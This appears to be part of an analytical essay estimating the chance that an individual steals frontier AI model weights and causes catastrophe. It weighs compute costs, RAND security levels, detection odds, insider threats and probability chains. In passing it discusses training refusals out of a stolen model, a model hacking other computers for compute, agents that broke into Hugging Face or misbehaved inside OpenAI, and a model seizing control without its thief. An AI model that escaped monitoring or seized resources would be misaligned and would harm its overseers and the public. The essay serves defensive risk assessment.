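Data-centre GPUs avoid the problems of memory and connection speed, and a thief who needs only 16 of them could try many providers. EconoTimes based its figure for the H100's advertised price on 36 listings from 34 providers. Cloud companies commonly limit how many GPUs a new customer can use, and may want to know who is paying. These restrictions could stop an anonymous hobbyist, but a businessman probably owns a company with a plausible reason to rent two servers.

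Large orders come with conditions that are much harder to meet. Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up, H200 long-term contract leasing exceeds 130,000* describes an offer of 64 H200 servers in north-west China at 132,000 yuan each per month. The customer had to sign for five years, with a deposit of two months' rent and another two months' rent in advance:

64 × 132,000 × 4 = 33.8 million yuan

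At seven yuan to the dollar, that is about $4.8 million before the machines start running, and the whole contract costs about $72 million. The contract would provide 512 GPUs, about 0.25% of the number at Colossus in March 2025.

The businessman could avoid renting by buying two servers and putting them in a building he owns. Shanghai Metals Market found a server with eight H20s, a weaker Nvidia GPU, on sale in southern China for 3.25 million yuan. It had the same 141 gigabytes of memory per GPU as an H200 server, so two of them could hold Mistral Large 4. The pair would cost about $930,000.

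An attacker could also steal cloud capacity. Some victims of criminals who resell access to AI models lost $1 million before cutting off the access, enough to rent 16 H200s for more than a year. But those criminals used models that were already set up. Someone who stole a model would have to install it, huge as it is, on another company's machines and keep it there. GPUs are expensive and scarce enough that their owner is likely to notice 16 of them doing somebody else's work, though perhaps not in the first few days.

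An individual can get enough computing power to run a stolen model, and probably enough to retrain it. Quietly buying two servers is safer for the attacker than the alternatives, because a developer that discovers the theft can ask cloud companies to look for its model. None of these options would give the attacker nearly as much computing power as a frontier developer has.

### How long a stolen model stays ahead

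Anyone can download an open-weight model, and Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimate that these trail the best closed models by about four months. A thief who took a model on the day of its release and needed a month to get it running would have about three months before anyone could download one as good. By then the developer would probably be working on, or selling, a better one.

The four-month gap is an overall estimate and may be wider for particular abilities. It could also grow. EconoTimes reports that American limits on advanced computing may delay new models from Z.AI and Moonshot AI, two Chinese companies that publish some of the strongest open-weight models. Z.AI's next model was due in November but may not appear until 2027.

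The most important exception is a model that the developer hasn't released. If a company keeps a finished model to itself for six months, and free models match it four months after its release, a thief who copies it as soon as it's finished has a ten-month lead over the public. An insider is much more likely than an outsider to know that such a model exists.

Developers also withhold some abilities from the models they release. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyberattacks, the highest level in its safety framework and one that none of its earlier models had reached. The public version refuses advanced cyberattack requests, and OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. A thief with the weights could try to train away the refusals and, if that worked, would have a model that ordinary customers can't buy. This is the best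 reason to think that a stolen model would be worth more than a free one.

How long this would stay true depends on the open-weight developers. According to news.at, Mistral says that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, but concedes that the model could make real attacks easier. Gerke reports that Large 4 refuses security work much less often than closed frontier models. Because its weights are public, anyone can retrain it to refuse less. Once an open-weight model is as good at hacking as Astra, OpenAI's restrictions on Astra will do little to prevent attacks.

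Until then, the restrictions give defenders time to use the strongest models to find and repair weaknesses. A thief who gets a copy in the first week can attack before they have finished, but stealing one four months later means taking a large risk for something that may soon be free.

### What one person could do with it

The evidence on hacking suggests that one person with a capable model could do serious damage to poorly defended organisations. The extortionist who used Claude in 2025 didn't need a stolen model. But harm on that scale is far smaller than the catastrophe keti had in mind.

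Biological weapons are a more obvious route to mass death. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. The precaution was sensible, but those test results are only weak evidence that the models would provide such help.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that resemble the steps in producing a virus. Some could use AI models and the rest had only the internet. The trial found no benefit from AI on its main measure, completing the core tasks. About four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with about five in the internet group (6.6%).

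This is only slightly reassuring. So few people succeeded in either group that the main measure could have missed a useful amount of help from AI, and the AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks. The participants also used models from mid-2025, and RAND's hacking exercise gave a very different result once newer models worked as agents.

There is good reason not to expect the same reversal in biology. An agent can carry out a cyberattack by itself because all the work happens on computers, but laboratory work needs materials, equipment and practical skill. A novice can ruin an experiment even with perfect advice. A rich attacker could hire trained biologists, but they would be the people most likely to recognise what he was making.

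A trial of novices is also weak evidence of what a trained biologist could do with a stolen model that no longer refuses anything. The biologist already has the practical skills and may lack only some specialist knowledge, which a model is well suited to provide. Very few people have both the training and the wish to kill on a large scale, but keti's argument requires only one such person.

### From a copy to control of the world

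Seizing control is much harder than causing mass harm, because the attacker has to defeat everyone else who has powerful AI. Without the very fast jump in capability that keti assumed, someone with two servers and a stolen model would face governments and companies with similar or better models and far more computers to run them on. The attacker might do a great deal of damage before being caught, but would have no obvious way to take control.

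Nobody knows whether a fast jump will happen. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Dramatic acceleration is closest to keti's assumption, but it favours the developer, because AI research uses a lot of computing power and a company with 200,000 GPUs has 12,500 times as many as a thief with 16.

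keti expected a malicious actor to make up ground by skipping safety tests. Suppose that the developer stops all its research for 90 days to test a new model while the thief carries on. Suppose too that the speed of research depends only on the square root of computing power, which is kind to the thief. The developer would normally work about 112 times as fast, so in those 90 days the thief would make less than one day's worth of the developer's progress:

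90 / √12,500 = 0.8

If speed depended only on the fourth root, the thief would gain eight to nine days. Recklessness alone can't make up for so little computing power.

The thief would have the best chance if the stolen model could make the jump on a couple of servers. The developer would have had that model first, but might have kept it under restrictions that the thief would remove. The model might also hack into other computers for more processing power, much as the agents got into Hugging Face in July. If it seized 1,600 GPUs, the developer would still have 125 times as many, and the owners would be losing about $264,000 worth of computing a day at H200 rates. The owners would probably notice, though perhaps not before the model had done some harm.

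keti also suggested that the attacker could prepare by giving the AI raw materials and physics textbooks, so that it could develop nanotechnology, or machines on the scale of molecules, as quickly as possible. A frontier model will already have learned plenty of physics from its training data. What it would lack is equipment and the results of experiments that nobody has done yet, and a pile of raw materials provides neither.

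The thief would also have to get the model to obey. An AI that could take over the world for the thief could presumably also do so without the thief, and someone who skips the safety tests is less likely to foresee this. That risk would matter a great deal to a businessman who wants power, though it might not matter to an attacker who only wants destruction.

keti put the chance that at least one attacker with the necessary information could take control at 0.5. Even if a fast jump is possible, a lone thief needs a couple of servers to be enough to start it, nobody stronger to get there first or stop it, and the model to do what the thief wants. Giving each of these a probability of 0.5, as keti might have done, produces a quarter of keti's figure:

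0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

0.5 is far too high an estimate of the chance that nobody stronger reaches the same goal first or stops the attacker, because the developer still has the same model and thousands of times as many GPUs.

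## How far does spending on security lower the chance?

Even keti expected a motivated attacker to have very little chance of success if mainstream AI research took security against such attackers very seriously. That does not establish how much security is enough or whether any developer has it.

### Five levels of defence

In its 2024 study on securing model weights, RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

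| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main additions | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Regular software updates, limited permissions, a second proof of identity at login, basic staff training | None specified |
| SL2 | Skilled individuals, and capable groups that aren't trying very hard (OC2) | Weights only on servers, logs of sensitive actions, guarded data centres, reviews by outsiders, security staff always available | None specified |
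| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Software that makes the weights hard to copy, approval by several people, constant monitoring, an insider-threat programme | Two |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state groups (OC4) | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, protection of the weights while the model runs | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Storage with no connection to the outside world, supervision of everyone who enters | Eight |

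SL1 is roughly what a company gets by using modern cloud services and setting them up sensibly. The experts scored the 38 routes assuming a victim at about this level, so their scores apply to a company that has spent very little on security.

SL2 is the level that matters most against a lone hacker, and most of its measures are ordinary. The company installs updates promptly, enforces strong passwords, encrypts its traffic, checks its suppliers' security, keeps track of every copy of the weights and pays outsiders to look for weaknesses. The hard part is doing all of this everywhere, because one forgotten server can undo good work elsewhere. RAND's chief concern at SL2 is such blind spots. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although they are one of the biggest risks to a company at this level, so a developer could reach it and still have no protection against an employee like Linwei Ding.

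At SL3, the developer assumes that somebody hostile already has access. Employees can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. Staff and automatic systems look for unusual behaviour, and the security team plants decoys that no honest employee has a reason to touch. The developer also hires an elite outside team, shows it the design and the code, and has it attack as an insider would. SL3 therefore has to hold against both the businessman's hired criminals and an employee who steals the weights.

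SL4 and SL5 are meant to defend against states. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) cites American government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. A company is very unlikely to build such a room because of the threat from an individual.

These levels come from expert judgement, and nobody has measured how often a company at each level resists attack. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, though some wanted SL3 slightly stricter or looser. The experts disagreed deeply about the top two levels.

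keti could also be right under RAND's definitions. A company at SL3 can "likely" thwart an OC3 attacker, but RAND doesn't give a percentage for "likely". A company that stopped 19 out of 20 attempts would surely qualify, and the attacker would still have a 5% chance. RAND also generally included a defence at a given level only if the matching attack scored above 1 for that class of attacker, and a score of 1 covers any chance of success up to 20%. A developer could therefore fully meet SL2 or SL3 while some individual still had a chance well above 1%.

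### Why an individual's chance falls faster than a state's

Ordinary security spending closes the routes a skilled individual depends on. That attacker scored highest on running unauthorised code and misusing login credentials, and SL2 counters both with timely software updates and strong logins. A state can use the same routes but has many others.

Suppose that a lone hacker has two workable routes into a company and a state has twelve, each with an independent 40% chance of success. The hacker's chance of getting in is 64%, and the state's is 99.8%. The company then spends money on the two routes that they share, which reduces the chance on each of them to 2%:

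Hacker: 1 − 0.98² = 0.04

State: 1 − 0.98² × 0.6¹⁰ = 0.994

The same spending cuts the hacker's chance from 64% to 4% and hardly affects the state's. The numbers are invented, but the difference between the two attackers doesn't depend on the exact figures.

If better security raises the cost of an attack from $5,000 to $50,000, an individual with $10,000 can no longer afford it, but a state with $10 million still can. States also pay less for each additional attack because they can reuse tools they have already built. An individual who is arrested doesn't get a second attempt.

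The businessman falls between the two. He can pay for an attack that costs $50,000, and his hired professionals know more routes than a lone hacker does. To deter him, the developer has to make the theft cost more than he is willing to spend, and his limit might be far more than the $1 million that RAND assumes for OC3. Early spending lowers an insider's chance the least, because strong logins and prompt updates don't stop somebody who already has an account. That chance should fall sharply only when the developer adds the controls of SL3.

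AI agents weaken the argument somewhat because they let one person try more routes of attack for less money. A developer that needed only SL2 to stop a lone hacker in 2024 may need much of SL3 to stop the same person today.

### Is one opening enough?

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, repeats keti's point that attackers need only one opening, in a discussion of how powerful open-weight models could help hackers. For entry, the saying is right. Suppose that a company has 100 possible openings and a 99% chance of keeping each one closed. The chance that at least one is open is:

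1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

Being 99% reliable at every point still leaves the attacker with a 63% chance of finding a way in.

After entry, the odds turn against the attacker. The thief now has to get through every remaining layer without anybody noticing, and the defender needs to notice only once. If an attacker has a 20% chance of passing each layer, the two independent layers of SL3 reduce the chance of success to 4%, and the four of SL4 reduce it to 0.16%:

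0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016

It matters that the layers are independent. If the same administrator account controls both, a thief who takes over that account gets past both at once, so paying for the second layer adds no protection against this thief.

An attacker can also avoid the layers by stealing a less secure copy of the weights, which RAND warns would leave them open to theft however good the security is elsewhere. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody has left such a copy on another machine, and a 50% chance that the attacker would find and take it. That adds about 5 percentage points to the attacker's chance, more than the 4% chance of getting through the two layers. Spending more on one kind of defence doesn't make up for a gap in another, so a company with excellent network security may still lose its weights to a bribed employee.

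### The chance of staying unseen

Time also works against an intruder. If an intrusion takes T days and the defender has the same chance, d, of detecting it on each day, the chance that it goes unseen to the end is:

(1 − d)ᵀ

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to estimate whether a thief can finish before the developer notices.

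| Daily chance of detection | Unseen for 7 days | Unseen for 30 days | Unseen for 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 74% | 16% |
| 5% | 70% | 21% | 0.01% |

If a developer raises its daily chance of detecting an intruder from 1% to 5%, the intruder's chance of staying hidden for a month falls from 74% to 21%. Forcing the intruder to stay longer also helps. Even at 1% a day, an intruder who needs six months has a 16% chance of staying hidden. keti's attacker can prepare at home for ten years without any risk of being detected this way, but the risk grows with each day spent inside the company's network.

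Brown and colleagues find that the size of the weights slows a theft less than had been assumed, so developers can't rely on it to keep T long.

Real figures for d are hard to find. Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, reported that intruders in the cases it investigated in 2024 had spent a median of 11 days inside before anybody detected them. If the daily chance were constant, it would be about 6%:

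1 − 0.5^(1/11) = 0.06

The median probably makes defenders look better at detecting intrusions than they are. It leaves out intrusions that nobody has ever found, and it includes cases where extortionists announced themselves to demand money, which a thief who wants a model has every reason not to do.

The formula also assumes that each day is independent of the others. In practice, an intruder who has gone unnoticed for a month may be using a method that the monitoring can't detect at all. Suppose that the defender has a 10% daily chance of catching half of all intruders and no chance of catching the rest. The average on the first day is 5%, but after 30 days far more than 21% of the intruders remain unseen:

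0.5 × 0.9³⁰ + 0.5 = 0.52

Buying more of the same monitoring would do little about the half that it can't see. A different kind of monitoring might.

An inactive intruder is harder to detect than one who is moving terabytes of data, so most of the thief's risk of being caught may fall in the last few days. That favours a developer that watches the weights most closely, even if it can't watch everything else as well.

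AI agents shorten T, the time an attack takes. If the defender has a 5% chance of detecting an attack each day, a three-day attack has an 86% chance of going undetected. Lowering that to about 21% would require a 40% daily chance of detection. Agents that work this fast may also be easier to notice, but someone has to notice them in time to act, which OpenAI failed to do in July.

### What particular controls have achieved

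Researchers have measured the effects of a few common defences in ordinary organisations. The strongest results are for multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft estimated that it cut the risk of a business account takeover by 99.22%, to about 1/128 of the risk without it. For accounts whose passwords had already leaked, the estimated reduction was 98.56%, to about 1/69.

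Most attacks on ordinary accounts are automated, and the attacker moves on when one fails. Somebody who wants the weights of one particular company will keep trying, so it would be a mistake to divide a model thief's chance by 128. Google published figures in 2019 that show the difference for its own users. A code sent by text message stopped all automated attacks and 96% of mass phishing attacks, but only 76% of targeted attacks, so targeted attacks got past the code six times as often as mass phishing. Physical security keys did better, and RAND includes them in SL2 for sensitive actions.

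Multifactor authentication is already part of SL1, so any serious frontier developer presumably has it and can't gain this benefit again. Taking over an account is also only one step in a theft.

Phishing training is a popular defence, but it works less well. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho and colleagues sent simulated phishing messages, which try to trick people into following a malicious link, to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. Training lowered the failure rate by only 1.7%. A company can therefore spend a lot on security and barely change an attacker's chance of getting in. The result also supports SL3's approach of assuming that somebody will eventually make a mistake and limiting what an attacker can do with it.

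None of these studies measured the theft of a model. They are good evidence that cheap measures can defeat most opportunistic attackers, but weak evidence about the rare person who has chosen one target and will spend years on it.

### What developers promise

Anthropic has been unusually specific about which attackers it aims to stop. Its ASL-3 security standard, which took effect in May 2025 with the model Claude Opus 4, covered criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and most employees. It excluded states that specifically target the company and about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. It also excluded "sophisticated insiders", employees who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request more access.

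keti's self-taught outsider and the businessman's hired gang both fall within that promise, but the member of the core team, to whom the critic gave a chance of up to 50%, does not. ASL-3 was in this respect weaker than RAND's SL3, which covers insiders without such an exception. Excluding these employees may have been honest, since a company shouldn't promise what it can't deliver, but it means that the promise says nothing about the most dangerous individual.

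Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has argued that some attackers don't need stopping at that level. Zhang quotes the September 2025 version of its safety framework, which Google DeepMind has since replaced. It discusses people with low to medium resources, who would gain the most help from AI in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such people, it says, are "unlikely to pose a substantial exfiltration threat" at the level of OC3 groups. ("Exfiltration" here means getting the weights out of the company.)

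The argument is partly right, because a person who needs an AI model to explain basic biology is probably not running a crime syndicate, and a syndicate with expert biologists needs the model less. But it assumes that people who are skilled at theft also tend to be skilled at making weapons. The businessman has money but neither skill, so he could pay others to steal the model and still need its help to make a weapon. A disgruntled software engineer may have excellent access to the weights but no knowledge of biology. AI agents also make it easier for someone with few resources to attack like someone with many. A developer that accepts the argument might stop at SL2 for such a model, which would leave it unprotected against the engineer.

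Other companies promise less. According to Bengio and colleagues, some developers commit to protecting their weights from crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment on security. Those others may have good security and prefer not to describe it, but outsiders have no commitment to hold them to.

The European Union asks for more in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. A signatory has to state which attackers its security should stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing. The duty doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download, which is reasonable, since a thief would gain nothing by stealing it. Each company chooses its defences, so two signatories may name the same attackers and have very different security.

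A California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to explain how they protect unreleased weights, which are the most valuable to a thief. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but what counts as a violation is unclear, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). That fine is small for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model.

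### Who checks

A security promise lowers an attacker's chance of success only if the company keeps it. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best, Anthropic's, scored 34%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the twelve scored zero for using internal auditors, who check whether a company follows its own rules. Most could score much higher by copying their competitors, since a company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

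Those scores are based on what companies have written, and a company may do more or less than it writes. They also cover risk management in general, not just security. The low marks are therefore a poor measure of how hard the weights are to steal, though they do indicate how little an outsider can check.

Developers also change their promises. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of these frameworks. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share falls to 48% if the 173 new commitments are also counted as changes. Zhu used AI models for much of the coding, and no one else checked it independently.

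In its largest revision, Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document, but didn't mention the connection in its account of the revision. The commitments still exist, but someone who reads only the main policy might think Anthropic had dropped them. Anthropic has also withdrawn three earlier versions of the compliance document, so outsiders can't verify its list of changes. The EU's code requires a company to send each update to the AI Office within five business days and to state how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that companies should have to list every change, because a general explanation can hide a weaker promise.

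A regulator can't tell from documents alone whether security measures work. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Systems with weak checks or weak enforcement had more frequent gaps in security. The paper's strictest proposal for AI includes in-person inspections, whistleblower protection, and government teams that try to break in. Leaving security to the companies costs the industry least, but Mitch, Malone and colleagues expect uneven results.

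Suppose that a developer's defences would hold an attacker's chance at 0.5% if they all worked as described. Suppose too that there is a 20% chance that something important doesn't work, in which case the attacker's chance is 10%:

0.8 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.024

The attacker's overall chance is 2.4%, and most of it comes from the possibility that the company is wrong about its own security. If inspectors reduced that possibility from 20% to 5%, the attacker's chance would fall to just under 1%:

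0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00975

In this example, checking the existing defences takes the attacker below the disputed 1% without a single new one.

Companies sometimes misjudge their own security, as Fireworks AI did when it had to correct its first account of what the intruders had reached. OpenAI says it has improved its monitoring since the Hugging Face break-in. That is probably true, given how badly the monitoring had failed, but the public has only the company's word for how much better it is.

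Methods for checking a developer's security are also immature. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. In July 2026, its list of work still to do included methods for auditing AI companies and a standard for the most demanding simulated attacks. Three of its authors work for a company that sells audits and simulated attacks to AI developers, and two of them own shares in it, as the paper discloses. Their financial interest is a reason for caution about how much auditing the paper recommends, but the standards are still missing.

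### AI as a guard

AI can help the defender as well as the thief. An AI model can read far more activity logs than a human team can, look for weaknesses before an attacker does, and suggest repairs. The priorities of Gekker and colleagues include AI that writes more secure code and AI that audits systems at scale. They give no measured results for either, so it is hard to say how much either would change a thief's chance of success.

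A good AI monitor would raise d in the detection formula, but it also has to produce few false alarms. If a company records a million events a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, the security team gets 1,000 false alarms every day. The team could then overlook an alarm caused by a real intruder. An AI model could also sort the alarms, provided it doesn't dismiss the real one.

Defenders have some advantages. A frontier developer can use its best model before anyone else has it, with no safeguards restricting it and thousands of times as much computing power as a lone attacker. It also knows its own network, which the attacker has to explore. But the developer still has to repair the weaknesses it finds. Gekker and colleagues note that cost and the work of fitting a repair into existing systems can delay it even when the solution is known, and an attacker can use the delay.

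AI agents inside the company add risk because an intruder who takes control of one gains the permissions it needs to write code or watch the network. Agents may also misbehave without any intruder, as OpenAI's did in July. Giving thousands of agents broad access creates a risk similar to hiring thousands of people without being able to interview them.

### What tighter security costs

Strong security slows research, because people who could once open a file have to ask for permission, wait for a colleague's approval or use an unfamiliar interface. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile. They also disagreed about limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Some thought these limits were very effective and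 caused little disruption, while others thought they would seriously hinder honest work without stopping a thief.

An interface that doesn't release the weights can reduce the conflict, because fewer researchers then need direct access to them. Building one good enough for experiments takes time and money, but researchers lose less once they have it.

The most useful measures against an individual are also among the quickest to put in place. Bengio and colleagues report that a coordinated effort could bring some improvements fairly soon, but that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years. A lone attacker can't normally tamper with chips at the factory, so a developer can greatly reduce the danger from one person before that work is finished.

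It may still decline to do even the quicker work, because it pays the whole cost and receives only part of the benefit. Suppose that tighter controls cost a developer $50 million a year in lost research and reduce the yearly chance of theft by an individual from 5% to 1%. If a theft would cost the company $500 million, the controls save it an average of $20 million a year:

0.04 × $500 million = $20 million

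On those figures, the company loses $30 million a year by protecting itself. If a theft would also do an average of $1 billion of damage to other people, the controls are worth $60 million a year to everyone together, so society should want them even though the company doesn't. Mitch and colleagues found that the bodies behind the security rules in other industries had acted on the belief that market forces alone wouldn't produce enough protection. They also warn that strict rules could burden small firms and slow innovation. A rule that required only SL3 would impose much less of that burden than one written to stop a state, and it would protect against nearly every individual who might attempt a theft.

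## What does the whole estimate come to, and which inputs move it most?

A stolen model leads to catastrophe only if the thief gets hold of a copy, manages to run it and then does enormous harm with it. The chance of all this is a product of three conditional probabilities, each of which is the chance of one step given that the earlier ones have worked:

P(catastrophe) = P(possession) × P(use, given possession) × P(catastrophe, given use)

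The first factor includes entry, because an outsider has to get into the developer's systems before copying anything, while an insider is already there.

If the three steps are equally likely, each needs a chance of about 22% for the total to pass 1%:

0.22 × 0.22 × 0.22 = 0.011

If one of the three steps has only a 1% chance of success, the thief's overall chance can't exceed 1%, even if the other two are certain. Halving the chance of any step halves the total, so halving the chance that a thief can steal a model lowers the estimate as much as halving the chance that the thief can run it once stolen.

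The least likely step is the biggest barrier, but another step may be more worth studying. Research on a step that everybody gives a 0.1% to 0.2% chance can change the total by a factor of two at most, while research on a step with estimates from 1% to 50% could change it by a factor of 50.

### Giving every unknown a half

In *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety*, keti gave each of three conditions a probability of 0.5. The trouble with this method is that the answer depends on how many conditions the author happens to list. Acquiring the code, for example, could become three conditions: getting into the network, finding the code and copying it out. Using it to take over the world could become another three: having enough compute, a fast enough jump in capability, and an AI that obeys. With the existence of an attacker, that makes seven:

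0.5⁷ = 0.008

keti's 12.5% has become 0.8%, although nobody has learned anything new about attackers or developers.

People make a similar mistake without meaning to. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* reports that people's estimates drift towards equal shares for the possibilities the questioner lists. Somebody who knows nothing about a burglary might put the chance that the burglar used a window at a half if asked only about the window, but at a quarter if asked to choose between a window, a door, the roof and the cellar. A later replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supports this finding but reports that the effect depends on context more than expected. Giving a range instead of a single number doesn't remove the effect. In the two studies behind *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people's lower and upper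 limits also shifted with the number of possibilities listed.

There is information about most of these steps, so one half is a poor default for their probabilities, though it would be reasonable for a yes-or-no question we knew nothing about. For example, a developer may have 12,500 times as many GPUs as a thief who wants to control the world.

### Multiplying small guesses along one route

The critic did the opposite, multiplying four small guesses about befriending and betraying a technology executive to get one in 20 million. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the misuse of such chains the "multiple stage fallacy". One of his examples was a blogger's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. The blogger quotes and answers the criticism in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016).

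Yudkowsky argues that people make three mistakes when they multiply the probabilities of a series of steps. They forget that each probability should assume the earlier steps have succeeded, and they ignore other routes to the same result. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so a sceptic can push any total towards zero by listing more steps.

The complaint about extreme numbers doesn't apply to the critic, whose four guesses range from 0.5% to 5%. It applies better to keti's guesses of one half, but keti used only three of them, so the total was still large.

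Forgetting to assume earlier success can matter a great deal. Suppose that half of all developers are careless and half are careful, and that an attacker can't tell which is which. The attacker has a 50% chance at each of three steps against a careless developer and a 5% chance at each against a careful one. The average is 27.5% per step, and simple multiplication gives about 2%:

0.275³ = 0.02

The true figure is three times as high:

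0.5 × 0.5³ + 0.5 × 0.05³ = 0.06

An attacker who gets through the first step has probably found a careless developer, so the remaining steps will probably be easier too.

The critic did ignore other routes, but adding more of them helps less than one might think. A hundred independent plans, all as good as befriending the executive, would still have a combined chance of only one in 200,000. To get near 1%, the attacker needs a much better plan, such as already working for the developer. Repeated attempts matter more here. The critic gave 1% for meeting the executive at all. If that were the chance in each year, 20 years of trying would raise it to 18%:

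1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18

That change alone shortens the odds from one in 20 million to about one in 1.1 million.

jefftk replies that his own probabilities did assume earlier success, that he saw only one plausible route to revival, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He concedes that it is very hard to imagine the earlier steps as real, and that this is a reason to take such estimates less seriously. He also admits that his first version had so many categories of "other" failures that they alone came to 75%. But he thinks the method makes people consider each step, and he points out that businesses use it with some success to predict how many people will go on to buy something.

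Nobody can count how many model thieves reach each stage of a theft, though, the way a business can count how many visitors reach each page of its website. The comparison supports multiplying conditional probabilities, but not anyone's guesses at their values. A short chain of probabilities is safer than a long one if its first factor covers every route to the weights and allows for retries.

### Three attackers and two levels of security

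The table below applies the three-step chain to a lone skilled outsider, a rich person who hires help, and an insider whose job lets them read the weights. Each input is an illustrative guess for one serious attempt, chosen to fit the evidence on that step. Catastrophe here means at least a million deaths or lasting control of the world.

"Basic" security is close to RAND's SL2, with some gaps. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were at that level in December 2024. He assumed about 1,000 employees at such companies could work with the weights every day, and thought Google might be at SL3. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Cyber Global Risk* (2026), participants in its discussions thought many AI companies were secured more like a university or a start-up. These are opinions,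 not the results of inspections, and some developers have tightened their security since.

"Strong" security means SL3 working mostly as intended. Dean counts a developer as secure against a class of attacker if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attempt to steal the weights in under two months, so an attacker in that class could still have up to a 5% chance of success.

| Attacker | Security | Possession | Use, given possession | Possession and use | Catastrophe, given use | All three, at most |
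|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone skilled outsider | Basic | 0.2–5% | 20–80% | 0.04–4% | 0.01–1% | 0.04% |
| Lone skilled outsider | Strong | 0.02–0.5% | 20–80% | 0.004–0.4% | 0.01–1% | 0.004% |
| Rich person who hires help | Basic | 2–20% | 60–95% | 1.2–19% | 0.01–1% | 0.19% |
| Rich person who hires help | Strong | 0.2–5% | 60–95% | 0.12–4.8% | 0.01–1% | 0.05% |
| Insider who can read the weights | Basic | 20–80% | 20–80% | 4–64% | 0.01–1% | 0.64% |
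| Insider who can read the weights | Strong | 2–20% | 20–80% | 0.4–16% | 0.01–1% | 0.16% |

The estimate of a lone outsider's chance of possession is low because no outsider appears to have been publicly confirmed to have stolen a closed frontier model. It is well above zero because small groups have stolen source code from large companies, and because AI models can now complete a 32-step attack on a network with no active defenders. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by frontier developers, describes the latest agents' hacking ability as a continuation of long-term trends, not a sudden jump. If that is right, the outsider's chance should keep rising unless defences improve as quickly.

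For the rich person, the earlier bribery example came to 7% where one recruit could copy the weights and 1% where two had to cooperate, and both figures fall within the ranges here. The range under strong security goes up to 5%, the most that Dean's definition allows.

The range for an insider under basic security includes the critic's 50%. Linwei Ding's theft from Google supports a high figure, though he took documents, not weights. Under strong security the range still reaches 20%, because Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excluded some insiders from its scope and a company can be wrong about how well its controls work.

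Using the stolen model depends mostly on having money and avoiding arrest. A month of computing is expensive for a lone hacker but trivial for a billionaire. An insider may have savings, but the police will know whom to look for. The ranges for use are the same under both levels of security. This slightly understates the value of good monitoring, because a developer that notices a theft early has a better chance of stopping the thief from running the model.

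The last step has the weakest evidence. Novices in the laboratory trial got no clear benefit from AI, but a trained biologist might. The range goes up to 1%, but anyone who expects a very fast jump in AI capability would put the upper end much higher.

On these inputs, an insider or a rich person facing basic security has a better than 1% chance of stealing the weights and running them, even at the low end. The lone outsider's chance ranges from far below 1% to 4%. With strong security, the low end falls below 1% for all three attackers, and the lone outsider's entire range is below 1%. The chance of causing a catastrophe stays below 1% for all three, even with every input at its highest.

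The extremes overstate the uncertainty in one respect, since the inputs are unlikely to all be at their lowest or highest at once. The inputs may also offset each other. A developer will probably give the most protection to a model that could help somebody kill millions, so a high chance of catastrophe may come with a low chance of possessing the model.

### Which inputs matter most

To see what each input contributes, start in the middle of every range and change one input at a time. Because the steps multiply, the sensible middle is the square root of the low figure times the high one. For the rich person's chance of possession under basic security, that is:

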